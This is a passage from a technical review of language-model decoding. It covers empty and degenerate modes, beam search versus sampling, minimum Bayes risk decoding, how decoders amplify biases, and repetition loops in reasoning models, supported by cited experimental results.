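The translation result is close to the 51.8% that Stahlberg and Byrne found for English–German. Fine-tuning on full replies made empty modes much rarer but did not eliminate them. Guanaco typically assigns the empty reply a probability of about 1 in 400,000, yet that reply is still the mode for one instruction in thirteen.

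Instructions that call for longer answers had empty modes more often, even though the probability of the empty reply stayed about the same or fell. The contamination argument predicts this, because longer answers usually allow more choices. Length alone does not explain it. Alpaca's mode was the first 151 tokens of the preamble when the instruction was to recite the Declaration of Independence, but it was empty when the instruction was to write a brief paragraph on the benefits of attending Arizona State University. The paragraph could be shorter, but there are far more acceptable ways to write it.

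The causes probably differ between models. Yoshida and colleagues attribute the story model's empty modes to the model itself. Its fine-tuning data were clean, yet it gave the empty ending a probability of 4 or 5 in 10,000, probably because fine-tuning did not fully replace what GPT-2 had learned earlier about when texts end.

Alpaca provides better evidence of contamination. For 46 of the 1,000 instructions, its most probable output was a tag meaning "no output", and Yoshida found this tag in 28 of Alpaca's 52,000 fine-tuning examples (about 0.05%). Even such a rare tag can be the most probable output because it is always the same text, whereas the probability of answering is divided among many possible answers.

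Other modes contained text but were still useless. Guanaco's mode was often a phrase from the instruction, and LLaMA's often repeated the instruction. When Yoshida blocked the empty output in LLaMA, 17.2% of the new modes were a command that closes a block of code in the typesetting language LaTeX. Yoshida suggests that refusals could become modes in the same way. Their wording varies little, so a refusal might be the most probable reply even if the model assigns refusals a total probability of only 1%.

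These are small models from 2023, and the percentages may not carry over to current ones. If the contamination argument is right, fitting the data more closely would not remove bad modes, but training that makes answers less varied might, because each remaining answer would then be more probable. When Yoshida asked GPT-4 for a sonnet 20 times in July 2023, 18 of the replies began with "Upon".

### Is the next most probable output any better?

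If high-probability outputs were bad in general, removing the empty one would only expose another bad one. Yoshida and colleagues tested this by searching for length-conditional modes, the most probable outputs of an exact length. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the overall mode was empty, with a log-probability of −7.91. The most probable four-token output was "Four people died", and the most probable twelve-token output was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", with a log-probability of −9.60.

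The other results were also good unless the required length was too short. Yoshida randomly chose ten sentences with empty modes and reference translations of 25 to 35 tokens. Eight of their twelve-token modes were grammatical, and none was repetitive. For the story model, all 30 randomly selected length-conditional modes were grammatical and relevant.

The search was practical only for texts of up to twelve tokens, which is too short to translate many of the sentences fully. Complete texts of a fixed length have low probability, so the search has a low bound and can abandon few branches. The results show that, although the most probable output is empty, the non-empty outputs the search found are fluent, but not that they are the best available. Yan and colleagues found that translation models rank their most probable outputs by quality little better than chance.

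For longer outputs, Yoshida and colleagues used an approximate method. A small classifier predicts from a partial output whether the finished one will have a desired attribute, such as a given length. Beam search then ranks each partial output by:

log P(partial output) + log P(finished output has the attribute | partial output)

By Bayes' rule, the guided search ranks partial outputs by their probability given that the finished output has the desired attribute. The researchers compared it with ordinary beam search, using a beam of 5 and making both methods stop at the length of the human translation. The guided search found the more probable translation for 62.5% of sentences, and ordinary beam search did so for 26.4%. Their BLEU scores were almost identical, but on BLEURT, a neural metric designed to capture meaning, the guided search scored 63.9 and ordinary beam search 59.9. Ordinary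 beam search often broke off in mid-sentence because it ranked partial outputs without accounting for where they would have to stop.

They then applied the method to LLaMA-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. A reward model labelled outputs as good or bad, and a classifier learned to predict those labels. Human raters preferred the guided output for 55.0% of 248 instructions and the ordinary beam search output for 30.5%, so LLaMA could produce better answers without changing its own probabilities. But some of the gain may have come from the reward model, since its labels reflected overall quality and not just whether an output was degenerate.

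### When the mode is clean and samples are not

Varied errors have the opposite effect, as in the earlier example of 100-word stories with a one in ten chance of a misspelling in each word. The mode has no mistakes, but the chance that a plain sample has none is 0.9¹⁰⁰, about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 38,000. (Yoshida and colleagues print 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is the chance that all 100 words are misspelled.)

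Exact search is therefore vulnerable to rare errors that always take the same form. Plain sampling is vulnerable to errors that are common but vary in form, and low temperature and truncation reduce these.

Some data contain both kinds of error. Yoshida imagines a program that predicts the next frame of a television picture when every frame has some random interference and one in a thousand is blank. Plain samples would show interference, while the mode, the single most probable frame, would be blank. The most probable frame that is not blank would be a clear picture, and this is the reason to search for a conditional mode.

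### Typicality

Even without errors in the data, the mode usually looks unlike a sample because it is not typical. Yoshida defines a typical output as one whose −log P is close to the entropy, the average of −log P over the model's samples. A typical output is therefore about as probable as an average sample.

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads. That sequence is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads, but more than 10²⁸ sequences have 60 heads. About 97% of samples have between 50 and 70 heads. A sequence with 60 heads has a −ln P of 67.3, which equals the entropy of the distribution in nats. The all-heads sequence is not typical, because its −ln P is only 51.1.

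Aboulalaâ gives two separate reasons to avoid the mode in text generation. A random draw almost never produces it, and a maximally predictable text carries little information. Typical sampling therefore keeps only tokens whose −log probability is close to the entropy at that step.

An atypical output can still be good. The story without spelling mistakes is just as atypical as an empty translation, but it is better than almost every sample. In other cases, whether the mode or a typical sample is better depends on the purpose. Yoshida describes four-word sentences in which each position has one common word with a probability of 10% and 90 rare words with a probability of 1% each. About two thirds of samples contain only rare words, while the mode contains only common ones. Yoshida considers such standard wording suitable for technical documentation but not for translating fiction, where style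 matters.

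## Which faults of beam search disappear when outputs are sampled instead?

Eikema and Aziz argue that researchers have blamed translation models for faults that come from searching for the most probable translation. Choosing the most probable answer makes sense when it holds most of the probability, as in many classification tasks. But a sentence has so many acceptable translations that even the most probable one may hold very little, and its faults are then weak evidence about the rest of the model's distribution.

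Eikema and Aziz also dispute the label bias explanation from the previous section. In their view, label bias affects models that receive their input piece by piece, whereas an ordinary translation model has the whole source sentence before it produces the first word. Murray and Chiang's helicopter program receives its input piece by piece. Eikema and Aziz accept that local normalisation might still affect what a model learns in training.

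### Do samples resemble human translations?

To test their argument, Eikema and Aziz trained six models, without label smoothing, to translate English to and from German, Nepali and Sinhala. They had 5.9 million sentence pairs for German but very few for Nepali or Sinhala. For each language pair, they set aside 6,000 sentence pairs from the training data and used them to compare human translations, plain samples and beam search outputs.

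Samples were about as long as human translations, while beam search outputs were usually shorter. Human translations usually matched the training data most closely in word frequency and word order, followed by samples and then beam search outputs. Much of the shortness therefore comes from the decoder, according to the sampling test from the first section.

The comparison uses averages over many sentences, so a model that returned random sentences in the right style, whatever its input, would also pass. It also covers only text from the same sources as the training data, where a model should do best.

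The result also depends on how the model was trained. Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, trained a simple classifier to tell an English–German model's outputs from human translations by their words. It identified beam search outputs with over 60% accuracy but could not detect plain samples. When they trained the translation model with label smoothing, its plain samples became the easiest outputs to detect, while beam search outputs hardly changed.

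Roberts and colleagues also measured how often a model copies the source sentence instead of translating it. Copies were more common in beam search outputs than in the training data, while plain samples contained them at nearly the same rate as the data. Sampling therefore removes the excess copying, but not the copying that the model learned from its data.

### How rare is the output of beam search?

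Eikema and Aziz then drew 1,000 plain samples for each input in the held-out training text and in separate test sets, and added up the probabilities of the distinct translations among them. The table gives the range across translation directions.

| | Held-out training text | German test sets | Nepali and Sinhala test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the probability that the samples cover | 16.4–57.8% | 6.9–9.1% | 0.2–0.9% |
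| Inputs for which all 1,000 samples differ | 3.3–37.0% | 41.5–46.7% | 52.1–87.3% |
| Inputs for which the beam search output is among the samples | 54.3–92.2% | 44.3–49.3% | 4.8–8.4% |

An output with a probability of 0.07% has an even chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 draws. For most Nepali and Sinhala test sentences, the beam search output is probably rarer than that.

Empty translations were rarer still. At least one appeared among the 1,000 samples for 7.2% to 29.1% of held-out inputs, depending on the translation direction, and for 2.8% to 33.3% of test inputs. Inputs with any empty translations had 1.2 on average. Across all held-out inputs, roughly one sample in 3,000 to one in 12,000 was empty. In Stahlberg and Byrne's test, exact search returned an empty translation for about half of the sentences. Sampling makes the fault rare but doesn't remove it, because the model still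 gives some probability to an empty translation.

In some tasks, the mode may not be rare. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) reports that in question answering, a set of beam search outputs covers more of the language model's probability than the same number of random samples, which often duplicate one another. Eikema and Aziz's argument is strongest when probability is spread over many different outputs.

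### The quality of a single sample

Sampling also has a cost. Eikema and Aziz scored translations with METEOR, which, like BLEU, compares them with a human reference but works better on single sentences. These are their results on the test sets:

| Method | German, both directions | Nepali and Sinhala, both directions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 37.1 | 24.3 | 28.6 |
| One plain sample | 23.6 | 21.8 | 22.4 |
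| Minimum Bayes risk, 30 samples | 34.4 | 26.0 | 28.8 |
| The best of 30 samples, chosen with the reference | 38.3 | 28.9 | 32.0 |

The gap between beam search and a single sample ranged from zero for English–Sinhala to 14.4 points for English–German. Roberts and colleagues found a similar gap of about 14 BLEU points. A model they trained for only a third of one pass through the data scored as well with beam search as the fully trained model did with sampling.

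Part of the gap comes from real mistakes, because plain sampling sometimes draws an implausible token. Another part comes from the metrics, which penalise a good translation if its wording differs from the reference. Human translators also vary in their wording, so Roberts and colleagues argue that a system cannot both match human variety and reach the BLEU scores that researchers describe as human-level.

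The last row of the table shows that the samples include good translations. When the reference translation was used to choose among them, 5 to 10 samples were enough to beat beam search for Nepali and Sinhala, and 15 to 25 were enough for the German test sets. In real use there is no reference, so the decoder needs another way to choose.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which chooses the candidate most similar to the model's other samples, gives each candidate h a score:

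score(h) = [u(h, s₁) + u(h, s₂) + … + u(h, sₙ)] / n

Here s₁ to sₙ are complete outputs sampled from the model, and u measures how similar two outputs are. The candidates are usually the same n samples, so the method needs about n² comparisons. The score estimates how similar h would be, on average, to a correct translation if that translation were drawn at random from the model.

Suppose a model produces four samples for a short sentence. The similarity of two outputs is the number of distinct words they share divided by the total number of distinct words across the two.

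| Sample | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The cat sleeps | 0.10% | 0.48 |
| A cat sleeps | 0.10% | 0.42 |
| The cat is sleeping | 0.10% | 0.39 |
| (empty) | 0.20% | 0.25 |

"The cat sleeps" shares two of four words with "A cat sleeps", two of five with "The cat is sleeping" and none with the empty output. Counting its match with itself as 1, it has the highest score, (1 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0) / 4, or about 0.48. The empty output is the most probable of the four but comes last because it matches only itself. Eikema and Aziz point out that an occasional bad sample therefore does little harm, whereas a search for the mode may return that bad output.

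Eikema and Aziz's sample-based decoder scored 28.8 overall, against 28.6 for beam search, which is weak evidence that it translates better. On the test sets, it beat beam search only when translating from English into Nepali and Sinhala, and it lost in the other four directions. They used METEOR both to choose the translations and to grade them, which favours their method. When they trained the models with label smoothing, beam search scored 29.7. Still, their results show that a decoder can use samples and come close to beam search.

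### Biases from the similarity measure

In *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller and Sennrich (2021) tested which faults of beam search the method removes, using 100 samples per sentence and several similarity measures. One measure, chrF, counts shared sequences of characters. It can favour precision (the share of a candidate that also appears in the other translation) or recall (the share of the other translation that appears in the candidate). A short candidate can easily have high precision but will have low recall.

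| Output | Average tokens, Azerbaijani–English | Average tokens, German–French |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 15.54 | 20.19 |
| Plain sample | 15.15 | 19.99 |
| Beam search with length normalisation | 14.45 | 19.62 |
| Minimum Bayes risk, chrF favouring precision | 12.99 | 18.02 |
| Minimum Bayes risk, chrF favouring recall | 15.88 | 20.89 |

All the minimum Bayes risk outputs came from the same models, so their differences in length come from the similarity measure. The measure that favours precision produced translations even shorter than those from beam search.

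The method also overused common words, though less than beam search did. A rare word appears in few samples, so a candidate that contains it has less in common with the rest.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding did much better with faults that make an output unlike the other samples. When Müller and Sennrich replaced about 10% of the training translations with copies of the source, beam search returned copies for around half of the sentences, and minimum Bayes risk decoding did so for fewer than 10%. It also reduced hallucinations, which are fluent translations unrelated to the source. But it did not beat beam search on clean text similar to the training data.

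Neural metrics have since become common similarity measures, but they have their own biases. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) used Gemini 1.0 Pro to produce 128 candidate translations per sentence. Compared with greedy decoding, choosing among them with the metric XCOMET-XXL raised the score on that metric from 82.3 to 89.9 but lowered sentence-level BLEU from 26.4 to 18.5. Human raters found that choosing with any single metric gave no improvement over greedy decoding, but choosing with a combination of metrics did. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that choosing with a single metric may favour fluent but inaccurate translations.

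Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), who organise the annual translation competition WMT, warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that automatic scores may favour systems that use minimum Bayes risk decoding or similar selection methods. They leave the official ranking to human judges.

The method remains in use with large language models. Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (*When is more search useful?*, 2026) generated 1,024 candidates per sentence with three Qwen3 models and a specialised translation model. With the specialised model, about 60% of sentences had reached at least 95% of their possible gain by 128 candidates, while others kept improving. Sentences gained most when the model was uncertain about its next token, with rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.69. This fits Eikema and Aziz's view that the method is most useful when a model is uncertain.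 However, these correlations again came from using the same metric to choose and grade the translations. When the researchers used different metrics for the two steps, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.43.

A similarity or quality measure can also add a social bias. *Watching the Watchers* (2024) examines translations of English sentences that don't reveal a person's gender. With greedy decoding, masculine forms outnumbered feminine ones by 45.7 points. Choosing among 50 samples with one quality metric raised the gap to 46.8, while a less biased metric lowered it to 43.5. Both changes are small compared with the imbalance the model already had.

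### How search amplifies a bias

A decoder that looks for the most probable output can make a majority in the data universal in its outputs. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give the example of photographs of female health workers that give no clue to the person's job. Suppose that two thirds of them are labelled "nurse" and one third "doctor". A perfect model gives "nurse" a probability of 2/3, and plain sampling keeps that proportion. Always choosing the most probable label labels every woman a nurse, while sampling at a temperature of 0.5 labels 80% of them nurses.

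Roberts and colleagues found that, in translation from German into English, plain sampling reproduced 35% of the uses of "she" in the human translations, while beam search reproduced only 4%. For "her", the figures were 33% and 2%. Beam search also replaced these words with male pronouns more often than sampling did, and it never replaced a male pronoun with a female one.

The size of this difference is unreliable because the two decoders used different models. Roberts and colleagues paired beam search with the model trained for a third of one pass through the training data, so that both systems would have the same BLEU score. That model may have learned less about rare pronouns.

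Their comparison of fully trained models is sounder. Lowering the temperature or using beam search shifted the output towards whichever pronoun was more common in the training data. This was the male pronoun when translating into English and "sie", which can mean "she", "they" or "you", when translating into German.

Beam search can also make translations follow the grammar of the source text too closely. *To Diverge or Not to Diverge* (Luo, Cherry and Foster, 2024) compared how often human translators and models keep the grammatical structure of an English phrase. For French, humans kept it for 37.9% of words and beam search for 44.7%. For German, the figures were 45.8% and 51.8%. Plain samples from the same models were less literal than the human translations, possibly because of label smoothing.

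Beam search's bias towards literal structures cannot come only from favouring what translators do most of the time. The bias was largest for structures that translators keep about half of the time, and it appeared even where literal structures were uncommon. One possible reason is that there is a single literal structure but many alternatives, which split the remaining probability. Luo and colleagues suspect the design of the models instead, but that would not explain why plain samples lack the bias.

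Amplification can grow if a model's outputs become training data for its successor. Suppose each round adds m human examples and k examples from the latest model, and training exaggerates a bias by at most δ. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the total exaggeration stays below δ(m + k)/m, provided larger datasets do not increase δ. If 80% of the new data comes from the model, the limit is 5δ.

In a test with GPT-2 over 13 rounds, the share of toxic outputs stayed at 14.5% with top-p sampling and fell to 11.5% with beam search. The amplification helped here because beam search suppressed minority outputs, and toxic text was in the minority.

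### Biases that sampling does not remove

Sampling cannot correct a bias that is already in the model's probabilities. *Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation* (Renduchintala, Diaz and colleagues, 2021) uses sentences that state the person's gender, such as "That physician is a funny lady!" The table shows how often the translation gave the occupation the correct gender.

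| Decoder | Spanish: fits the stereotype | Spanish: contradicts it | German: fits the stereotype | German: contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 5 | 80.9% | 44.2% | 67.7% | 39.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 79.5% | 44.9% | 65.0% | 39.2% |

Beam width made little difference. When greedy decoding chooses the wrong gender, the model has ranked the wrong form above the right one. Because the sentence makes the gender clear, this is a model error. Plain sampling would sometimes draw the correct form but often repeat the mistake.

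In open-ended writing, sampling more freely can narrow the gap between groups while making the text more negative about all of them. In *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022) had GPT-2 complete sentences about people from different groups, and a classifier judged whether each completion showed low regard for them. As the temperature increased, the share of completions showing low regard rose from 15.6% to 28.1% for women and from 26.6% to 32.9% for men. The gap narrowed from 11.0 to 4.8 percentage points only because the share for women rose faster.

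### Samplers that do not follow the model

Sampling protects against amplification only if the samples come from the learned distribution. They may not in diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in an order the decoder chooses. Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) studied stories by one such model, LLaDA, in *Who Gets Unmasked?*. The model gave a 66% probability that a story's manager was a woman, but its default sampler, at a temperature of 0.5, wrote a female manager in only 21% of stories.

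LLaDA's sampler draws a token for every blank and keeps the draws with the highest probabilities. If it draws "she" where "he" is more probable, it is less likely to keep the word than if it had drawn "he", and it may draw again later. Che and colleagues estimate that this multiplies the odds of the more probable option by about 2.3, which lowers a 40% chance of the less probable option to 22%. For the manager, this would have favoured women. The reversal probably comes from the order in which the sampler fills the blanks, because it starts where the model is most confident, and the context it writes there tends to lead to a male character.

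Che and colleagues corrected the sampler without retraining the model. They first drew the pronoun from the model's probabilities, then generated the rest with the usual sampler. Across 60 occupations, the share of women in the stories then closely followed the model's probabilities.

They also tested Qwen2.5-7B, which generates one token at a time. Its share of female characters rose only from 78.6% with plain sampling to 81.7% with greedy decoding. This average could hide larger shifts towards men in some occupations and towards women in others.

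## Are repetition loops caused by the model or by low-temperature decoding?

Repetition loops are another fault that appears mainly when a decoder favours the most probable tokens. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) studied them in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. When GPT-2 continued a news story about unicorns in the Andes, beam search with a width of 32 kept repeating the name of a Mexican university, while plain sampling produced incoherent remarks about "Bolivian Cavalleros". Researchers call both failures text degeneration.

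Holtzman and colleagues then used each decoder to generate 5,000 web page continuations of up to 200 tokens. They counted a continuation as a loop if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also measured perplexity, or how hard a text is for the model to predict. A perplexity of 12 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 12 equally likely tokens.

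| Source of the text | Ends in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.28% | 12.4 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.5 |
| Beam search, width 16 | 28.94% | 1.5 |
| Top-k with k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.5 |
| Plain sampling | 0.22% | 22.7 |
| Top-p with p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.1 |

By the sampling test, the loops come from the decoder, because plain samples end in loops no more often than human text does. The incoherence comes from the model, which, according to Holtzman and colleagues, gives too much total probability to tens of thousands of improbable tokens. They proposed top-p sampling to remove those tokens, and with p = 0.95 both measures came close to those of human text.

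They also considered whether beam search was missing better text to which the model gave a higher probability. They rejected this explanation because human text has a much lower probability per token than beam search output. They suggested that human writing rarely keeps to the most predictable words because people avoid stating the obvious, and therefore doubted that larger models alone would solve the problem.

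### Loops in reasoning models

Loops became less common as models grew and their training data improved, but they returned with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They generated 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. Loosening the definition to ten appearances of a ten-token sequence mostly added false positives, such as harmless reuse of a formula.

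| Model | Responses that loop under greedy decoding |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Loops became rarer in every model as the temperature rose, so the swap test suggests that the decoder causes them. The differences between models, however, suggest that the learned distribution is at fault. The two OpenThinker3 models are distilled, meaning their developers trained them on responses from a stronger "teacher" model, QwQ-32B. The perfect-model test usually lacks a standard for comparison, but here the teacher provides one. A student that had learned QwQ-32B's distribution perfectly would loop in about 4% of its greedy responses, but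 the smaller student looped in 30%. The decoder is the same in both cases, so most of the smaller student's loops depend on errors in what it learned.

Pipis and colleagues also compared the five easiest and five hardest problems in each 15-problem paper, judged by each model's accuracy at a temperature of 0.8. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of responses to the hard problems and 13% of responses to the easy ones. Unlike the other models, the Phi-4 models looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then kept repeating sentences about how they would present it.

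### When the useful step is hard to learn

Pipis and colleagues propose two ways that learning errors cause loops. In one, the model has not learned which useful step to take, but it can always take an easy step back to an earlier point, such as restating the problem.

Their Proposition 3.1 makes this precise. Suppose there are n equally common situations, each with its own correct action. In every situation, the training data show the correct action with probability 1 − p and the same easy action with probability p. If a model cannot tell the situations apart, the best it can do is match the average frequencies. It gives the easy action probability p and each of the n correct actions probability (1 − p)/n.

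Suppose the easy action has probability p = 0.3 and the rest is split equally among n = 5 useful actions that the model cannot distinguish, so each gets 0.14. The useful actions have a combined probability of 70%, but greedy decoding picks the easy action because it is the most probable single action. If that action leads back to the same situation, greedy decoding picks it again. The easy action is the most probable whenever n exceeds (1 − p)/p, which for p = 0.3 means three or more useful actions. Sampling at a temperature of 0.2 gives the easy action a probability of about 90%, compared with about 48% at 0.5 and 30% at 1.

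To test whether real networks behave like this, the researchers trained an 85-million-parameter Transformer to find its way through star-shaped graphs. In each graph, a start node leads to a central root, and five separate paths of four steps each lead out from the root. The input includes a list of the connections and the goal, which is the end of one path. The training examples are walks that, at each node, move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. Choosing the next step is hard only at the root, because every other node has a single way forward.

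A perfect model would go straight to the goal under greedy decoding. The trained model mostly moved back and forth between the start and the root, and reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, although picking a path at random would succeed in 20%. With paths of two steps, the model learned the correct choice at the root, and the loops disappeared. (These are the corrected figures, since an error affected the graph experiments in the paper's first version.)

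One real response shows a similar pattern. While solving a problem about pairing letters, OpenThinker3-1.5B began to repeat that each pair is in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the response just before the final loop and had both student and teacher continue it five times with greedy decoding. The student looped every time and the teacher never did. The researchers then sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7, and GPT-5 found ideas that would help solve the problem in 34 of the teacher's and one of the student's. At a temperature of 1, the counts were 32 and 8. This is a single example, but both models used the same decoder and started from the same text, so the difference must come from their probabilities.

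### When the same error recurs

Loops can also arise when every option is easy to learn. In another version of the graph task, the training walks choose one of the five paths at random, follow it to the end, and return to the root if the goal is not there. A perfect model would give each path a 20% probability at the root. The trained model's probabilities were off by only around five percentage points, but it tended to favour the same paths each time it returned. Under greedy decoding, it visited the path it favoured most 11.8 times on average and reached the goal in 44% of cases. At the positive temperatures tested, it reached the goal about 99% of the time.

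The second-ranked option at the root stayed the same between consecutive visits 60% of the time, even though greedy decoding never selected it. This suggests that the model was not just copying its own earlier choice, and Pipis and colleagues conclude that the errors themselves persist. They saw the same pattern in OpenThinker3-1.5B, which reached a contradiction in a divisibility problem, started again and repeated the mistake several times.

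This experiment is weaker evidence that the model is at fault than the experiment with a hard step. A perfect model would produce an exact five-way tie. Greedy decoding with a fixed tie-breaking rule would then take the same path every time and reach the goal in only 20% of cases, which is worse than the trained model did. Greedy decoding is therefore unsuited to this task even with a perfect model.

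Changing the training data solved the problem. In another version of the training walks, the probability of taking each path already visited was lowered by 0.1, and that probability was shared among the unvisited paths. A model trained on these walks never revisited a path under greedy decoding and always reached the goal.

### Why loops are hard to leave

Once a loop begins, each repetition makes another more likely. Holtzman and colleagues found this in GPT-2 for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including randomly chosen ones. If repetition raised the probability of each token in a 20-token phrase to 99.9%, plain sampling would repeat the whole phrase 98% of the time. A higher temperature therefore helps much more before a loop starts than after it is established.

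A few repetitive training examples may be enough to cause this. Pipis and colleagues replaced one in a thousand of their graph walks with an endless loop between the start and the root. The model behaved normally at first, but as a loop continued, the probability of returning to the start rose towards 1. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) reports a strong correlation in ordinary text between repetition in the training data and degeneration in the output. Making models ignore some of the repeated words during training greatly reduced degeneration.

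### Does a higher temperature solve the problem?

Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap. At high temperatures the loops largely disappear, but the OpenThinker3 students still write longer responses than their teacher. The sampling test therefore finds a fault in the students' distributions even when no response loops. (Each model kept its default top-k and top-p settings, so these were not exactly plain samples.)

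In the graph experiments, the researchers also trained a model for the task with a hard step, using walks that sometimes explored a wrong path. At a temperature of 1, this model reached the goal in 72% of cases, compared with almost none under greedy decoding. But its walks averaged 67.4 steps, versus 24.6 for a perfect model. On the task with recurring errors, the trained model averaged 29.6 steps and a perfect one 29.9. How much raising the temperature helps thus depends on the size of the learning errors. It keeps decoding from amplifying small errors, but it cannot make up for a model that learned to give a useful step too little probability.

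Loops can persist at a temperature of 1. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 700 problems designed to provoke loops, such as long divisions and logic puzzles. The table shows how often four reasoning models looped on them.

| Model | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92.1% | 62.0% | 18.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 46.0% | 30.1% | 20.1% |
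| Qwen3-8B | 35.6% | 29.3% | 10.7% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 53.2% | 41.2% | 47.9% |

The researchers also allowed more candidate tokens at higher temperatures, so temperature was not the only difference between these settings. Most of the loops that remained at a temperature of 1 were repeated digits. For the distilled Qwen model, loops of whole sentences fell from 61.4% to 3.9%, while loops of digits fell only from 30.6% to 14.9%.

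Some of the digit loops may be correct answers. Duan and colleagues count any repeated run of digits longer than 500 tokens as a loop, and one of their sample problems is to compute the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so a correct response would end in 700 zeros.

They found no clear link between loops and either model size or distillation. At a temperature of 0.6, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped about half as often as the ordinary Qwen3-8B. So distillation doesn't necessarily cause loops, but this doesn't undermine the comparison between OpenThinker3 and its own teacher.

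### Training models not to loop

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, blame the usual training objective, which rewards a model for giving the correct next token a high probability. Their alternative also penalises it for giving certain other tokens a high probability:

loss = −log p(correct token) − α × Σ log(1 − p(c))

The sum covers every token c that has already appeared in the text, except the correct next token, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 1, an unwanted repeat with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.1 adds 0.1. In a further stage, the model generates continuations, and the loss penalises tokens in repeated sequences.

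In greedy continuations from a model trained on Wikipedia, 44.2% of four-word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. The token penalty reduced this to 28.3%, and adding the penalty on whole continuations reduced it to 5.8%. Perplexity on human text rose only from 25.6 to 26.7. Human raters compared the new model's beam search output with top-p samples from the original. Crowdworkers preferred the new model's output 59% of the time, which was not statistically significant, and a smaller group of language researchers preferred it 83% of the time.

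These results show that training can prevent loops, but not that the original probabilities were wrong. Welleck and colleagues offer more direct evidence. The original model's top prediction repeated one of the previous 128 words 62% of the time, while the actual next word did so 49% of the time. But this compares the model's most probable words with the words people actually wrote. Even a perfect model might show a gap, because common words such as "the" are often both the most probable prediction and a repeat.

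*A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) points out that the token penalty can also raise the probability of irrelevant tokens. Li and colleagues argue that the penalty and several other remedies all work because they penalise repetition in the training data.

Developers now train reasoning models to avoid loops. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* reports the loop rate of a small model after each stage of training. Fine-tuning on examples of reasoning reduced the rate only from 15.7% to 15.0%. Training on pairs of responses, with looping responses marked as the worse choice, reduced it to 4.3%. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for repeated sequences reduced it to 0.4%.

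Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026) describes a later method, which finds the token that begins the first repetition and trains the model to prefer other plausible tokens there. Under greedy decoding, the method cut the loop rate of Qwen3.5-4B from 22.9% to 1%. Training for too long often created new loops.

This method also separates the benefit of avoiding loops from any other benefit of randomness. Before the training, Liquid AI's own test model scored better on benchmarks as the temperature rose. Afterwards, both models did best near greedy decoding and worse near a temperature of 1. For these small models, a high temperature had helped mainly by preventing loops. It had also reduced accuracy, but the loops had hidden this effect.

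### Changing the decoder instead

Besides raising the temperature, engineers can apply a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens already in the text, or forbid repeated sequences. Neither requires retraining, but both can suppress legitimate repetition. Welleck and colleagues note that blocking repeated sequences removes repeats that occur naturally in human text. A mathematical solution, for example, may need the same expression many times. A mild penalty also doesn't always prevent loops, which still occurred when Duan and colleagues applied one in all the tests in the table above.

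Pipis and colleagues report that most providers of reasoning models advise a fairly high temperature to avoid loops. Recent advice for large open models is to use a temperature of 1:

- For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* lists a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 1, which amounts to plain sampling. For a newer variant, DeepSeek recommends a top-p of 0.95 when the model works as an agent.
- For general tasks in Qwen3.6's thinking mode, FriendliAI's *Qwen3.6 Highlights* gives a temperature of 1, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20, with no repetition penalty.
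- Xiaomi's *model hyperparameters* (2026) gives defaults of 1 and 0.95 for its MiMo-V2.6 models, and in some cases the service enforces these values whatever the user requests.

Liquid AI's small reasoning model is an exception. *LFM2.5 1.2B Thinking* recommends a temperature of 0.05, which is close to greedy decoding, and a mild repetition penalty of 1.05. The low temperature is practical because training had already removed nearly all of the model's loops.

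## How much do sampling settings and serving software change refusals?

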